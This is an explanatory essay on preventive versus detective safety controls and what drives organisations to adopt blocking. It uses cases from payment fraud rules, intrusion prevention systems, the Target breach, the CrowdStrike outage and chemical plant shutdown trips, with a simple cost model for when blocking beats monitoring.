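# What triggers the move from detective to preventive safety controls

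## Preventive and detective controls, and how to identify what caused a shift

Organisations guard against error, fraud, attack and accident with measures such as locks, passwords, inspections, alarms and approval rules, which auditors and engineers call controls. A preventive control stops a harmful act before it takes effect, while a detective control reveals the act as it happens or afterwards and leaves the response to someone else. NSAC's *How Many of Your Primary Controls Are Preventive?* (2021), a column for accountants, illustrates the difference with door and gate locks, which prevent a burglary, and a security camera, which records one.

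In computer security, chemical plants and banking, organisations often watched for harm and responded to it for years before they installed controls that block it. Understanding what prompted that change is useful now because companies face the same choice with AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person involved. According to a 2026 article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, most companies can log what their AI systems did but cannot stop an action before it happens.

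### Definitions from auditing

Auditors of US-listed companies follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), when they examine financial controls. It defines preventive controls as those that aim to prevent errors or fraud that could distort the accounts, and detective controls as those that aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, wrote *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) for federal agencies. The standards distinguish preventive from detective controls by timing. A preventive control works before an unintended event, and a detective control discovers the event afterwards so that someone can correct it.

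Some classifications add a corrective control. FedVTE, a US government cybersecurity training programme, describes it as one that responds to an incident, fixes it and limits further damage. AS 2201 has no such category, and GAO treats correction as part of detection and considers a detective control effective only if the corrective action comes in time. This dependence is the main weakness of detective controls, because an alarm doesn't reduce harm if nobody responds to it.

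### One payment, four controls

Suppose a bank customer in the euro area owes a builder €4,000. A fraudster has broken into the builder's email and sent an invoice with a different account number. The customer types the builder's name and the fraudster's number into the banking app and orders an instant transfer.

The bank logs the order, with the time, the amount and the two accounts. The log will be useful to the police, but it does not affect the payment.

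The bank may also run software that looks for unusual transfers. It flags this one because the sum is large and the customer has never paid that account before, and it sends an alert to a fraud analyst. But the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires the money to reach the receiving account within ten seconds of the order, so the money has gone by the time the analyst opens the alert. The log and the alert are both detective controls, and any steps the bank then takes to recover the money are corrective.

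A soft stop is a warning or approval prompt that the user can click through. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. If the two do not match, the bank must warn the customer that the money may go to somebody else. The customer can still authorise the transfer, and the regulation forbids banks from using the name check to prevent this.

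A hard block is a stop that the person or system being stopped cannot override. The same regulation lets customers set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per transaction. If this customer has set €3,000, the bank must refuse the €4,000 order, and the customer cannot click through the warning to send it. The block is hard only for that order, because customers may change the limit at any time before they place an order. A victim being persuaded by a fraudster on the telephone could raise it and try again. A limit that only bank staff could raise would be a fully hard block.

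Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe two kinds of warning in hospital software. Soft stops usually require a doctor only to acknowledge the warning, while hard stops halt a dangerous order unless the doctor takes a substantial step, such as consulting a pharmacist. They report that well-designed hard stops have done better at changing unsafe plans. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates for medication warnings that can exceed 90%, and describes overriding as a habit learned from false alarms. A high override rate does not prove recklessness, because many of the warnings are wrong and doctors are right to dismiss them, but the habit carries over to warnings that are correct.

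### Where the line blurs

An automatic block usually contains a detector, because it has to detect a harmful act before it can stop it. *Intrusion prevention system (IPS)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines an IPS as a system that does everything an intrusion detection system does and can also try to stop the intrusion, ideally before it reaches its target. Administrators can usually turn off the blocking so that the system only detects intrusions.

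The same technique can be preventive or detective. GAO lists data matching, which compares a claimant's details with another database, under both headings. Checking a claim against death records can prevent an improper payment if the agency does it before paying, or detect one if the agency does it a month later. Similarly, a data-validation rule can reject a faulty entry automatically or flag it for review.

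A monitor is preventive if it can halt an act before it takes effect, even if a person makes the decision, and detective if it alerts someone only afterwards, however sophisticated its software. Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay certain payments by up to a further 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party, according to *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* (2024), a note by the law firm CMS. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* gives the purpose of the delay as letting the bank decide whether to execute the order. The fraud analyst who could only report a ten-second transfer can therefore prevent a delayed one, with the same software and the same alert.

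Whether a control is preventive or detective also depends on which act counts as the harm. A bookkeeping check that catches a false invoice after a clerk has entered it is detective if the harm is the false entry. If the clerk's manager corrects the books before publication, the same check is preventive if the harm is publishing misstated accounts. Similarly, a bank that notices a stolen password and freezes the account has detected a break-in and prevented a theft. Anyone claiming that an industry moved from detection to prevention has to define the harmful act first and keep to that definition, or a change in how controls are described will be mistaken for a change in practice.

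### Six candidate triggers

GAO instructs managers to consider preventive controls first, reasoning that they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. Where managers can't implement one, GAO tells them to strengthen and speed up detection. Practice varies much more than this advice suggests. NSAC reproduces benchmarking figures from more than 500 companies, in which preventive controls made up 45% of primary controls for companies at the 25th percentile and about 70% at the 75th. These figures count controls and don't measure how much harm each one averts, but they show that companies use very different mixes.

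One reason to hold back is that a block also stops harmless acts. A log entry about an honest payment inconveniences nobody, whereas a refused payment does, and the total cost of such false alarms depends heavily on how rare the harmful acts are. A blocking control can thus sit on the market for years with few users. The trigger is the change that turns it from available to widely used. There are six main candidates:

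- An accident, meaning a disaster, breach or large fraud that changes what managers or the public will tolerate.
- A mandate, which is a legal or regulatory rule that requires a particular control.
- A liability shift, which is a rule that moves a loss onto the party able to prevent it and leaves the method open.
- An insurer's condition. The insurer refuses cover, or charges more for it, unless the customer installs the control. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password, is one such control.
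- A supplier's default, where the maker of a product ships it with the block switched on and users have to act if they want it off.
- A fall in the cost of blocking, either because the equipment gets cheaper or because it makes fewer mistakes.

A mandate specifies which control a company must use, while a liability shift changes who pays for a loss. They are easy to confuse because both are rules that can cost a company money, and the European regulation on name checks includes both. It requires banks to compare names with account numbers. Under a later paragraph, a bank that has complied is not liable for a transfer to the wrong account number, but a bank whose failure to comply causes a defective payment must refund the customer. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October*, a notice from the Finnish financial industry's association, tells customers that whoever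 continues past the warning accepts full responsibility for the payment. The liability rule here enforces the mandate, because a bank cannot avoid the refund by substituting a better method of its own.

A pure liability shift would make banks bear the loss from misdirected transfers but would not mention name checks. Some banks might then check names, others might delay large payments, and a bank with few such losses might decide that refunds were cheaper than either. A mandate should therefore produce the same control everywhere on roughly the same date, including in places where it does little good, while a liability shift should produce a variety of methods, concentrated where the losses are. A mandate also need not push banks towards blocking payments, since this one requires a soft stop and prohibits a hard one.

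### Four questions for each case

Knowing the candidates does not tell anyone which of them was responsible in a given industry. Four questions narrow it down:

1. Was the block already available?
2. What changed just before most organisations adopted it?
3. Who paid for it?
4. Did similar organisations that were not exposed to the trigger adopt it too?

Whether a preventive control was already available shows whether a company lacked the means to adopt it or the motive. In 2021 the NSAC column described MFA as a standard feature of many cloud services and urged companies to implement it as an easy win. A lack of technology cannot explain why companies that already had the feature had not turned it on. If no workable preventive control existed before a shift, a fall in cost is the most likely cause.

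The second question is about most organisations because the first few adopters are poor evidence of what caused the wider shift. They may have suffered a loss of their own or employed an unusually cautious engineer. The trigger is whatever led most of the industry to change, perhaps decades later.

Who pays for a block is evidence of why it was adopted. When a company buys one with its own money and no rule or contract requires it to, the likely reasons are its own losses or a lower price. When a supplier builds the block in and switches it on, many users will have made no decision at all. For the name check, the regulation requires banks to provide the service for free, and banks were generally not liable for transfers sent to a wrong account number that the customer had supplied. They had a fairly weak financial reason to build the check unprompted, so the mandate is a more plausible explanation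 for its spread.

The comparison with unexposed organisations is the most demanding of the four, and usually the most informative. If they adopted the block at the same time, the supposed trigger was unnecessary. The name check has a comparison group, because banks in EU countries outside the euro, such as Poland and Sweden, have until 9 July 2027 to comply. If most of them introduce the check long before the deadline, the mandate would look less important. The comparison is still imperfect, because those banks know the deadline is coming, and a banking group that operates in several countries may prefer to build one system for all of them.

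### Two traps in the case histories

Accidents that led to reform are remembered through books, inquiries and anniversaries, while accidents of similar size that changed nothing are forgotten. Because of this selection bias, anyone who studies only the remembered cases will overestimate how much accidents drive reform.

Research on natural disasters shows how large the distortion can be. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) note that earlier work drew mainly on single cases or small groups of cases. They compared disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011, measured against each country's long-run average, with the change in its disaster-reduction policy between that period and 2011–2015. Neither the number nor the severity of disasters was associated with improved policy, and the correlations were very weak and slightly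 negative.

Yet 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement. A historian who picked a disaster-struck country from this sample would therefore have had a good chance of finding reform after the disaster, and could easily have written a convincing account of how the disaster caused it. The historian's conclusion would also have depended on which country they picked. Chile and Japan are both rich, and deaths rose to about two and a half times the usual level in Chile and more than three times in Japan. But Chile reported one of the largest policy improvements in the study, while Japan reported almost none.

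The study is a limited guide to safety controls because governments graded their own progress, a few years is a short time for legislation, and national policy on floods and storms is very different from a shutdown valve in a chemical plant. Still, it is a reason to ask, whenever an accident is credited with triggering a move to blocking, how many comparable accidents led to no change. It does not show that industrial accidents never trigger blocking.

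Several triggers also often arrive together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a shift. GAO's 2025 standards put new emphasis on preventive controls, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that GAO said the revision drew on lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic and cyberattacks. The standards took effect with fiscal year 2026. A federal agency that installs a new payment block that year does so after both a run of incidents and a new rule, and perhaps a drop in software prices. The incidents may have led to the rule and the rule to the block, in which case listing them as separate causes would be misleading. One way to check is to count the agencies that installed blocks between the incidents and the rule. If many did, the incidents were enough to prompt them. If hardly any did, the incidents had their effect through the rule, and without it most agencies would probably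 have kept recovering payments after the fact.

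## When a block is worth its false alarms: intrusion detection and prevention

A company deciding whether to block suspicious activity or only log it has to weigh the legitimate business that blocking would stop against the attacks that logging would let through. Computer networks are a good place to study this choice because products that block attacks have been on sale since about 1998, and many of the companies that bought them chose not to turn blocking on.

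### The decision rule

Suppose a control flags an act, and let p be the chance that the act is harmful. A harmful act that goes ahead causes a loss L. If the company only detects the act, it can recover a share r of that loss, for example by reversing a payment, and is left with a loss of (1−r)L. Stopping a harmless act costs C, which covers lost sales, delay and staff time spent on complaints.

Watching costs nothing if the act was harmless, and blocking costs nothing if it was harmful. For each flagged act, the expected cost of watching is therefore p(1−r)L and the expected cost of blocking is (1−p)C. Blocking is better when

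p(1−r)L > (1−p)C

or, rearranged, when (1−r)L is more than (1−p)/p times C. The fraction (1−p)/p is the number of harmless acts that the control flags for every harmful one. If nine flags in ten are wrong, the unrecoverable loss from an attack has to be more than nine times the cost of a wrong stop.

The value of p depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all acts that are harmful. Suppose 1 act in 10,000 is harmful and the control catches 99% of those. Out of a million acts, 100 are harmful and the control flags 99 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless acts, it raises 9,999 false alarms, so p is only about 1% and the unrecoverable loss must exceed about 101 times C. If it flags only 0.01% of the harmless acts, false alarms drop to about 100, p rises to about 50%, and the loss must exceed only about C.

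| Share of harmless acts flagged | False alarms per million acts | p | Loss L needed if none is recoverable | Loss L needed if 90% is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 101 × C | 1,010 × C |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 10 × C | 101 × C |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 1 × C | 10 × C |

The last two columns show why the speed of an attack matters. The faster a theft happens, the less time there is to intervene, and a ten-second transfer leaves almost none. If faster attacks cut the recoverable share from 90% to nothing, that strengthens the case for blocking as much as a tenfold cut in false alarms would.

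The rule is a simplification. It leaves out the work of investigating alerts when the control only watches, and counting that work makes blocking worthwhile sooner. It also leaves out harmful acts that the control never flags, since the control can't block those or raise an alert about them.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The 1-in-10,000 figure comes from a medical example in Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). A patient tests positive on a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The patient has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. People usually guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

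Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection systems, which search a network's activity for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users that writes a million log entries a day. If each event produced about ten entries and there were two break-ins a day, 2 of every 100,000 events would be break-ins. A detector that caught both and flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events would be right in two-thirds of its alarms. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

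Catching more attacks does little to raise the share of alarms that are correct. At the stricter false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are correct when the detector catches 70% of attacks, and 66% are correct when it catches all of them.

Axelsson was worried about people ignoring alarms, not about wrong blocks. There were no experiments on computer security staff, but research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. This complicates the decision rule, because r depends on somebody responding. When a detector is noisy, most of the acts it blocks are harmless, but watching is also ineffective because staff stop reading the alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

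He expected no improvement, because faster computers would write more log entries without a matching rise in attacks. Some narrow detectors have since come within a factor of ten of the accuracy he asked for. *Stitch*, a tool described in *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information* (2026), is designed to detect intruders who use one hijacked machine to reach another. It raised 38 alerts in 32 days on a public web server, a false alarm rate of 0.006%. But even for an accurate detector, p is zero if nobody attacks. All 38 alerts counted as false alarms, so blocking would have interrupted 38 harmless connections and stopped no attacks.

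### Gartner's 2003 verdict

An intrusion detection system reads a copy of the network's traffic and so can't slow it down. An intrusion prevention system usually sits inline, meaning traffic has to pass through it, so it can drop whatever looks like an attack.

Large attacks did not automatically create demand for blocking. In a presentation from the early 2000s, the security vendor IntruVert Networks listed the Code Red and Nimda worms among the reasons the intrusion detection market was growing. It cited an estimate that such events had cost $3.2 billion.

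In June 2003 Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, called intrusion detection systems (IDS) a "market failure" that would be obsolete by 2005. Its main complaint was that they produced masses of alerts, most of them false, which staff had to sift through. People remembered the announcement as "IDS is dead", but it also criticized intrusion prevention systems, the new products that blocked attacks. Bekker (2003), in *Gartner*, quoted the analyst Richard Stiennon as saying that these had "also stalled". Gartner recommended firewalls that could inspect the content of traffic and block attacks themselves.

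By September, Gartner had softened its advice. According to the passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Gartner's New Take on IDS* (2003), companies should keep detecting intrusions but should not buy stand-alone detection systems for their networks. Gartner expected better algorithms and faster processors to trigger the move to prevention by making it easier for firewalls to both detect and block intrusions. It predicted that most large companies would work this way by 2006.

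In a May 2003 talk, *Identifying Opportunities* (Stanford eCorner, 2003), John Thompson of the security company Symantec said that customers, especially in finance, now wanted prevention. A year later, his colleague John Harrison said in *IDS and Gartner* (Sterlicchi, 2004) that technology chiefs at large banks wanted to be sure a block would cause no accidents during "a million dollar second of processing". If a wrong block costs $1 million, switching a control with the worked example's 1% false alarm rate to blocking is worthwhile only against attacks that would cost more than about $101 million. Banks could therefore reasonably want the technology but distrust the products on offer.

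Suppliers responded by trying to block only where they were confident, meaning where p in the decision rule was high. NFR Security planned a product that would score each threat, drop traffic that matched a known attack and leave less certain cases to an analyst.

The shift Gartner predicted took longer than it expected. In 2019, its *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, by Lawson and Watts, described firewalls as still absorbing intrusion prevention at the edge of the network, and stand-alone products were still on sale.

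### Blocking tools that only watch

By 2017, 87.6% of respondents to a survey described in NSS Labs' *Detection and Prevention* had an intrusion prevention system. That figure does not show how many had turned on blocking.

TippingPoint (2008), a maker of intrusion prevention systems, commissioned a study in which the research firm Infonetics interviewed 169 people who managed such systems. TahawulTech reported that the share running the device inline, where it can block traffic, ranged from about 55% of Sourcefire's customers to 91% of TippingPoint's. Many who ran it inline still left some filters in alert mode. TippingPoint's lead is weak evidence that its product was better, because TippingPoint paid for the study and companies that already wanted to block traffic may have chosen its product. John Pescatore of Gartner said that customers could take up to a year to become confident enough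 to block.

False alarms were one of several obstacles to inline blocking. In another Infonetics survey, which CIOL reported, nearly 60% of devices were inline, and only 15% of respondents gave false alarms as a reason for keeping a device out of the traffic's path. Respondents to the TippingPoint study also mentioned reliability, throughput and delay. These problems affect all traffic, not just flagged acts, so the decision rule understates the drawbacks of an inline block.

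A later survey, SANS's *Not Your Fathers IPS* (2013), gives a better idea of how companies divided their traffic. Hewlett-Packard sponsored the survey, which had 439 responses. Only 11% of respondents blocked automatically on all their traffic, but 80% used some automatic blocking, and 28% limited it to events they could block with great assurance. That last practice is close to what the rule recommends, so the 11% figure isn't necessarily a sign of timidity.

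Companies were more cautious with web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites and online services. Ponemon's *The State of Web Application Firewalls* surveyed 595 practitioners and found that only 22% of their organisations' firewalls both detected and blocked attacks. Help Net Security's *Organizations dissatisfied with WAFs ineffective protection, time-consuming management, high cost* (2019) reports from the same research that 43% of organisations used theirs only to generate alerts. The two figures are hard to reconcile, partly because one counts firewalls and the other counts organisations. The security company that sponsored the survey also had an interest in finding dissatisfaction. Still, detection took up a lot of staff time at these organisations, an average of 45 hours a week spent responding to alerts.

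Direct measurements of email avoid the problems of sponsors and self-reporting. The owner of an internet domain can publish a DMARC policy to ask mail services to reject, quarantine or take no action on messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. Many owners who publish a policy don't use it to block mail. Berezin (2026) found 458,467 domains with a policy, but only 46.9% of these policies were set to quarantine or reject all failing mail. The Internet Society measured a different set of domains and found that 64% of policies were set to do one or the other. According to Berezin, Google and Yahoo's 2024 requirements for bulk senders clearly led more owners to publish a policy, but the share of policies set to quarantine or reject was slightly lower than a month earlier.

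### Target in 2013

In late 2013 thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the attack from press coverage and outside experts' work. Target had not finished its own investigation, so the report's account of what Target's security team did is second-hand.

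The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target rarely required such contractors to use multi-factor authentication, which cyber insurers would later demand. By 30 November the attackers had infected most of the chain's tills and were installing a second program to send the card data out of the network. FireEye, Target's malware detection system, raised an urgent alert at each installation. It could have deleted the program automatically, but the security team had not allowed that and did not act on the alerts. Data began to leave on 2 December. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December.

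The first FireEye alert came about two days before the first data went out, so a prompt response could have saved nearly everything, and r could have been close to 1. Leaving deletion switched off was defensible for a retailer that feared losing a legitimate file in its busiest season, but only if somebody was going to respond to the alerts. Nobody did, and r turned out to be close to zero.

The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought the team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system went off often. That would be an example of Axelsson's problem, although there are no published figures on how many alerts the team received.

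### "Assume breach"

One possible lesson from Target was to switch the automatic deletion on, but many security specialists in those years were drawing a different lesson from such attacks. The "kill chain" in the title of the Senate report is a framework published in 2011 by researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin. It divides an attack into seven steps, from research on the victim to the theft itself, and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The researchers argued that conventional defences couldn't keep out skilled, persistent attackers and that companies should monitor their systems continuously.

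Security staff called this outlook "assume breach", meaning that they should plan as though an intruder is already inside. In 2014 a Gartner analyst recommended spending less on anti-malware software, intrusion prevention and encryption and more on detection and response, according to Rapid7 (2014), which sold a detection product. In 2003 Gartner had told customers to stop buying detection systems and spend the money on firewalls that block attacks. In 2015 Daniel Kennedy of 451 Research said in Global Security Mag's *451 Research* that security managers were continuing to move from preventive controls towards monitoring and incident response.

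This was compatible with the decision rule, which applies only to acts that a control flags. A new kind of attack that no filter recognises gets through in either mode, and the only way to limit the loss is to notice the intruder's later steps and respond quickly.

Companies had difficulty finding people to respond. In the 451 Research survey, only 24% of enterprises had round-the-clock monitoring by their own staff. For *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (2021), Axon, Erola and colleagues asked 30 practitioners in 2019 how commonly organisations used each of 20 controls. The most frequent answer was "almost always" for malware defences and "rarely" for both log monitoring and incident response. These are the impressions of a small group, but they suggest that "assume breach" changed the advice more than the practice. Companies did not clearly abandon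 blocking, either. The share of very large firms with intrusion prevention on their own premises fell from 86% in 2017 to 70% in 2019, but NSS Labs thought that firms might be deploying it in other ways.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor paralysed millions of Windows computers and caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Geller. The sensor runs on customers' machines to detect and stop attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the most powerful part of the operating system, where a faulty program can crash the whole computer.

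CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor small files describing suspicious behaviour. It tested a new template for these files in March, and the first four updates based on it worked, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024). In July it sent two more, and a bug in its checking software let one through with faulty data. The template used 21 inputs, one more than the sensor's code supplied, and the sensor crashed when it tried to read the missing one. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

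The outage came from an update meant to improve the detection of new attack techniques, as The Hacker News (2024) explained, so it wasn't strictly a harm caused by blocking. A tool that only watched from inside the kernel could have failed in the same way. The outage wasn't a false alarm either, because the sensor did not mistake a harmless act for an attack. The decision rule therefore needs another term for this risk. If a tool has a chance q of a failure that causes a loss F, its total benefit over all the acts it flags must exceed qF before it is worth installing. F can be enormous when millions of machines receive the same update at once.

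The repairs were meant to reduce q and F without giving up blocking. CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading beyond the data it has, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Microsoft announced that partner security companies would have to release updates gradually, to one group of machines after another, and watch for problems. It also worked on remote recovery for machines that could not start. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), it promised partners a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary apps.

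### How far accuracy and attack speed explain the shift

Whether companies block an act depends a good deal on how accurately they can detect it. Robert Ayoub, an analyst at Frost & Sullivan, told SC Media's *Traffic control* that many enterprises ran prevention systems in basic detection mode and blocked only known attacks, if anything. *WAPP* (2026) describes software that learns what normal requests to a website look like and writes rules to block the rest. In experiments, when the input field accepted only a narrow range of values, the rules stopped attacks that a standard set of filters had missed. False alarms were the main limitation in free-text fields, where an honest user can type almost anything.

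Better technology does not remove this trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) discusses a detection rule that identified malware by the label a program sends when it requests a web page. A harmless program used the same label, so every request it made set off an alert. A more specific rule would have avoided these false alarms but missed more attacks.

The evidence on speed is thinner. Cloudflare's *State of Application Security 2024* (2024) reports that the company, which filters traffic for websites, saw an attempt to exploit one newly discovered flaw 22 minutes after somebody published a demonstration of it. No analyst can reliably investigate and respond that quickly, so r is low and blocking is more attractive. But a filter can't block an attack that it doesn't recognise. BetaNews' *Over half of public vulnerabilities bypass web application firewalls* reports research by Miggo Security,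 which found that leading suppliers took 41 days on average to publish a firewall rule for a specific flaw, while attack code appeared within hours, so for much of that time a company has no specific block to switch on.

Both factors are visible in how suppliers now introduce blocks. Cisco (2026) recommends starting in detection mode and moving to prevention only after testing. Cloudflare follows a similar sequence on its customers' behalf. On 25 August 2026 it moved four new detections from logging to blocking, according to its *WAF Release* (2026). The next day, with a serious flaw in the web software Next.js publicly known, it issued an emergency release with a new rule that blocked from the start.

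Without a mandate, then, accuracy and speed led companies to block selectively over more than two decades, not to move generally from detection to prevention. They still faced some outside pressure. In the 451 Research survey, 26% of security managers called compliance a key driver in getting projects approved, nearly the same share as for risk assessment (26.5%). One practitioner told Axon and colleagues that companies outside heavily regulated industries mostly "will not put in the effort" unless somebody forces them. Rules may therefore have helped to sell the equipment, but they did not necessarily determine how companies used it. Target passed an assessment against the card industry's security standard in September 2013, two months before its security team left FireEye's automatic deletion switched off.

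## Accidents as a trigger: alarms and automatic shutdowns in chemical plants

Chemical plants are a good test of whether accidents push an industry from detective to preventive controls. One failure can kill people and wreck a site within minutes. Official investigators reconstruct the worst accidents in detail, and their reports often show which safety equipment the plant had, which it lacked and which had stopped working.

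### Three layers on a storage tank

Suppose a pipeline is filling a tank with petrol. Engineers protect the tank with several layers, each meant to work if the others fail.

Level control is the first safeguard against overfilling a petrol tank. A gauge shows the level on a screen in the control room, and an operator or a computer stops the flow when the tank is full enough. If the level keeps rising, an alarm sounds and the operator has to close a valve or telephone whoever controls the pipeline. If the level rises further, an automatic trip with a separate sensor closes the valve without anyone having to act. A wall around the tank, called a bund, can hold petrol that escapes, but it only limits the damage.

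If the harm is defined as the spill, the alarm can also be preventive, because an operator who responds in time can keep the petrol in the tank. But it doesn't prevent the spill if the operator is busy, confused or used to ignoring it. This section therefore looks at what led the industry to move from prevention that relies on an operator to automatic prevention.

Suppose a tank's level control fails once every ten years, starting an overfill each time. Suppose the alarm then fails 1 time in 10, either because it is broken or because the operator does not respond. With only these two layers, the tank spills petrol once a century on average, so a company with 100 such tanks should expect about one spill a year.

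Now add a trip with one sensor and one valve. A trip spends nearly all its life doing nothing, so it can break without anybody noticing until the next test. If dangerous failures happen at a rate of λ a year and staff test the trip every T years, the chance that it breaks between two tests is about λT. The break is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average it goes unnoticed for half of it. The average probability that the trip fails when needed is therefore roughly

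λT/2

as long as λT is small. With a failure rate of 0.01 a year and yearly tests, that is 0.005, and spills fall to 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 a year.

| State of the trip | Probability that it fails when needed | Spills per year | Average time between spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trip | – | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Tested every ten years | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Tested every year | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
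| Tested every month | 0.0004 | 0.000004 | 240,000 years |
| Broken without anyone knowing | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |

A trip needs its own sensor because multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip share a gauge, and the gauge is stuck in 1 of every 100 overfills. That fault alone causes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 spills a year, which is 20 times the rate for a trip tested yearly.

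A trip can also shut the flow off when nothing is wrong. Suppose this happens once in ten years and costs C each time, and that a spill costs L. The trip averts about 0.01 spills a year, so, leaving aside the cost of equipment and tests, it is worth having if 0.01L is more than 0.1C, that is, if a spill costs more than ten false trips. A petrol depot should meet that condition easily if a false trip only delays a delivery. In a refinery, a false trip can stop production for much longer, and restarting the unit is dangerous. Engineers often fit three sensors and let the trip act only when two agree, so that one faulty sensor cannot shut down the plant.

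### From accident to rule

In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The court of inquiry traced it to a temporary pipe that the company had installed to bypass a reactor. The inquiry's main lesson was about how companies modify their plants, and an automatic shutdown was not the obvious remedy for a badly designed pipe. Two years later, a runaway reaction near Seveso, Italy, released dioxin over nearby towns. The European Community adopted its first directive on major industrial accidents in June 1982, almost six years after Seveso.

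The United States took longer to act. In December 1984 toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of an American company, but the US had no national process safety rule for another seven years. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. Nine months later the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, proposed a rule. Oil & Gas Journal's *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures* attributed the proposal to several major accidents, so Pasadena was probably not the only cause.

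Congress then required the rule in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, according to *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). OSHA published its *Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992) in February 1992, 28 months after Pasadena and more than seven years after Bhopal. EPA's own rule, which also covers the risk to people living near a plant, followed in June 1996.

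### What the rules require

None of these rules required an automatic trip. The Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's *Program Directive 12249* (2023) describes OSHA's rule as emphasising management controls rather than specific engineering guidelines. A company must analyse what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. If its analysis supports relying on an alarm and an operator, it can comply without a trip.

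| Text | What it requires | Does it require a trip? |
|---|---|---|
| European directive, 1982 | Identify major hazards, take suitable measures and inform the authorities | No |
| OSHA process safety rule, 1992 | Analyse hazards, document safety systems and follow good engineering practice | No |
| EPA risk management rule, 1996 | Analyse hazards, run a prevention programme and send EPA a plan | No |
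| ISA S84.01 (1996) and IEC 61511 (2003) | Design, test and maintain trips so that they are reliable enough | Only if the company's analysis calls for one |

The engineering standards in the last row cover "safety instrumented systems", the technical name for automatic trips with their sensors and valves. ISA is an engineering society, and IEC is an international standards body. If a company's analysis shows that a trip must fail less than 1 time in 100, the standards explain how to achieve and demonstrate that. The trip in the worked example would meet this requirement because it fails 1 time in 200 (0.005).

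The standards are voluntary, but OSHA's rule gives them some legal force. The rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). OSHA (2000) confirmed in a letter that an employer who met all the requirements of S84.01, along with the rule's other requirements for trips, would be in compliance. OSHA later accepted the 2004 US version of IEC 61511 on the same terms, according to Control Global's *OSHA endorses ISA-84 standards*.

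OSHA also used the standard against a company. In April 2004, an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois killed five workers. According to Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs*, OSHA cited the company that October for failing to document that control equipment installed before 1997 met good practice, and named S84.01 as an example of such practice. A voluntary standard could therefore have consequences, though in this case they came only after the explosion.

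Installing the hardware took longer still. Eight years after S84.01 appeared, and two decades after Bhopal, many companies had yet to implement the standard or an equivalent, according to Control Global.

### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit and overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges. The drum overflowed, and the liquid shot out of its stack into the open air and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

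None of the tower's level indicators was working properly that day. The drum's high-level alarm did not sound. An investigator said in EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* that the alarm could have alerted operators to the emergency. Thirteen years after OSHA issued its rule, the tower had no automatic shutdown triggered by a high level.

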